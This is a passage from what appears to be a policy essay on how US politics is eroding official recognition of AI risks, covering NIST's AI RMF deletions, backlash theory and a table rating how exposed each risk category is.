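Users who depend on a common method have little reason to defend every risk it covers. Businesses defended the AI RMF both before and after the White House ordered the deletions. In its 2025 response to the consultation that preceded the Action Plan, IBM wrote that American diplomacy should keep using the framework to align AI policy with allies (quoted in Schlenoff, *Keynote for ANSI Innovation Summit*). Ten industry associations later asked the Commerce Department to preserve the framework's structure. But the deletions were still among NIST's tasks in March 2026, according to the agency's *Artificial Intelligence Update* (2026).

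Victims have a stronger motive if they know they are victims. Patashnik and Zelizer give the example of Medicare, the American health insurance programme for older people. President Lyndon Johnson was confident that its beneficiaries would mobilise to protect it, and they did. But beneficiaries don't always succeed. Congress let several popular expansions of benefits from the Covid-19 pandemic expire. A policy can also create opponents, and *Limiting Policy Backlash*, by Patashnik, proposes ways to limit the coalitions that form against it. Colorado's act had already created opponents by the time anyone could benefit from it.

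Protections for children have best survived the fight over state laws. The FRONTIER Act would keep state rules that protect minors while restricting other duties on developers. Parents notice harm to their children, and legislators of both parties want to be seen preventing it. Adults misled by a chatbot may never realise it. Paediatricians offered states a ready alternative to the federal vaccine schedule, but no profession plays a similar role for AI risks. Privacy groups such as the Electronic Privacy Information Center have contested each federal move, but they cannot issue a list that states already know how to use.

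### Which risks look most exposed

The risks most likely to lose recognition cause gradual harm, have victims who cannot easily identify themselves, and have a name that one political party dislikes. This table is a judgement based on the situation in early December 2026.

| Risk | What protects its listing | What threatens it | Exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber attacks and weapons | EU code, state laws, regular company tests, security agencies | Secrecy about government tests | Low |
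| Loss of control | EU code, state laws, recent incidents | Dispute over how likely the worst outcomes are | Low, if incident reporting continues |
| Abusive sexual images | EU ban, identifiable victims | Little organised opposition | Low |
| Harmful manipulation | EU code, experiments | Few regular tests, hidden victims | High outside the EU |
| Discrimination | General equality law, notices in Colorado from 2027 | Federal hostility, delayed EU rules | High |
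| Misinformation | Voluntary guidance | Partisan dispute over the word, cancelled research | Highest in the United States |
| Environmental damage | Voluntary guidance, local opposition to data centres | Federal hostility to climate policy | High under that name |

The environmental entry could recover fastest. In an NBC exit poll cited by Lau and colleagues, more than half of voters said AI and data centres had heavily influenced their choice of candidate. Many people who would never defend mentioning "climate change" in a NIST document may object to a higher electricity bill. Legislators could therefore restore some of the same measurements, such as how much power a model uses, as consumer protection.
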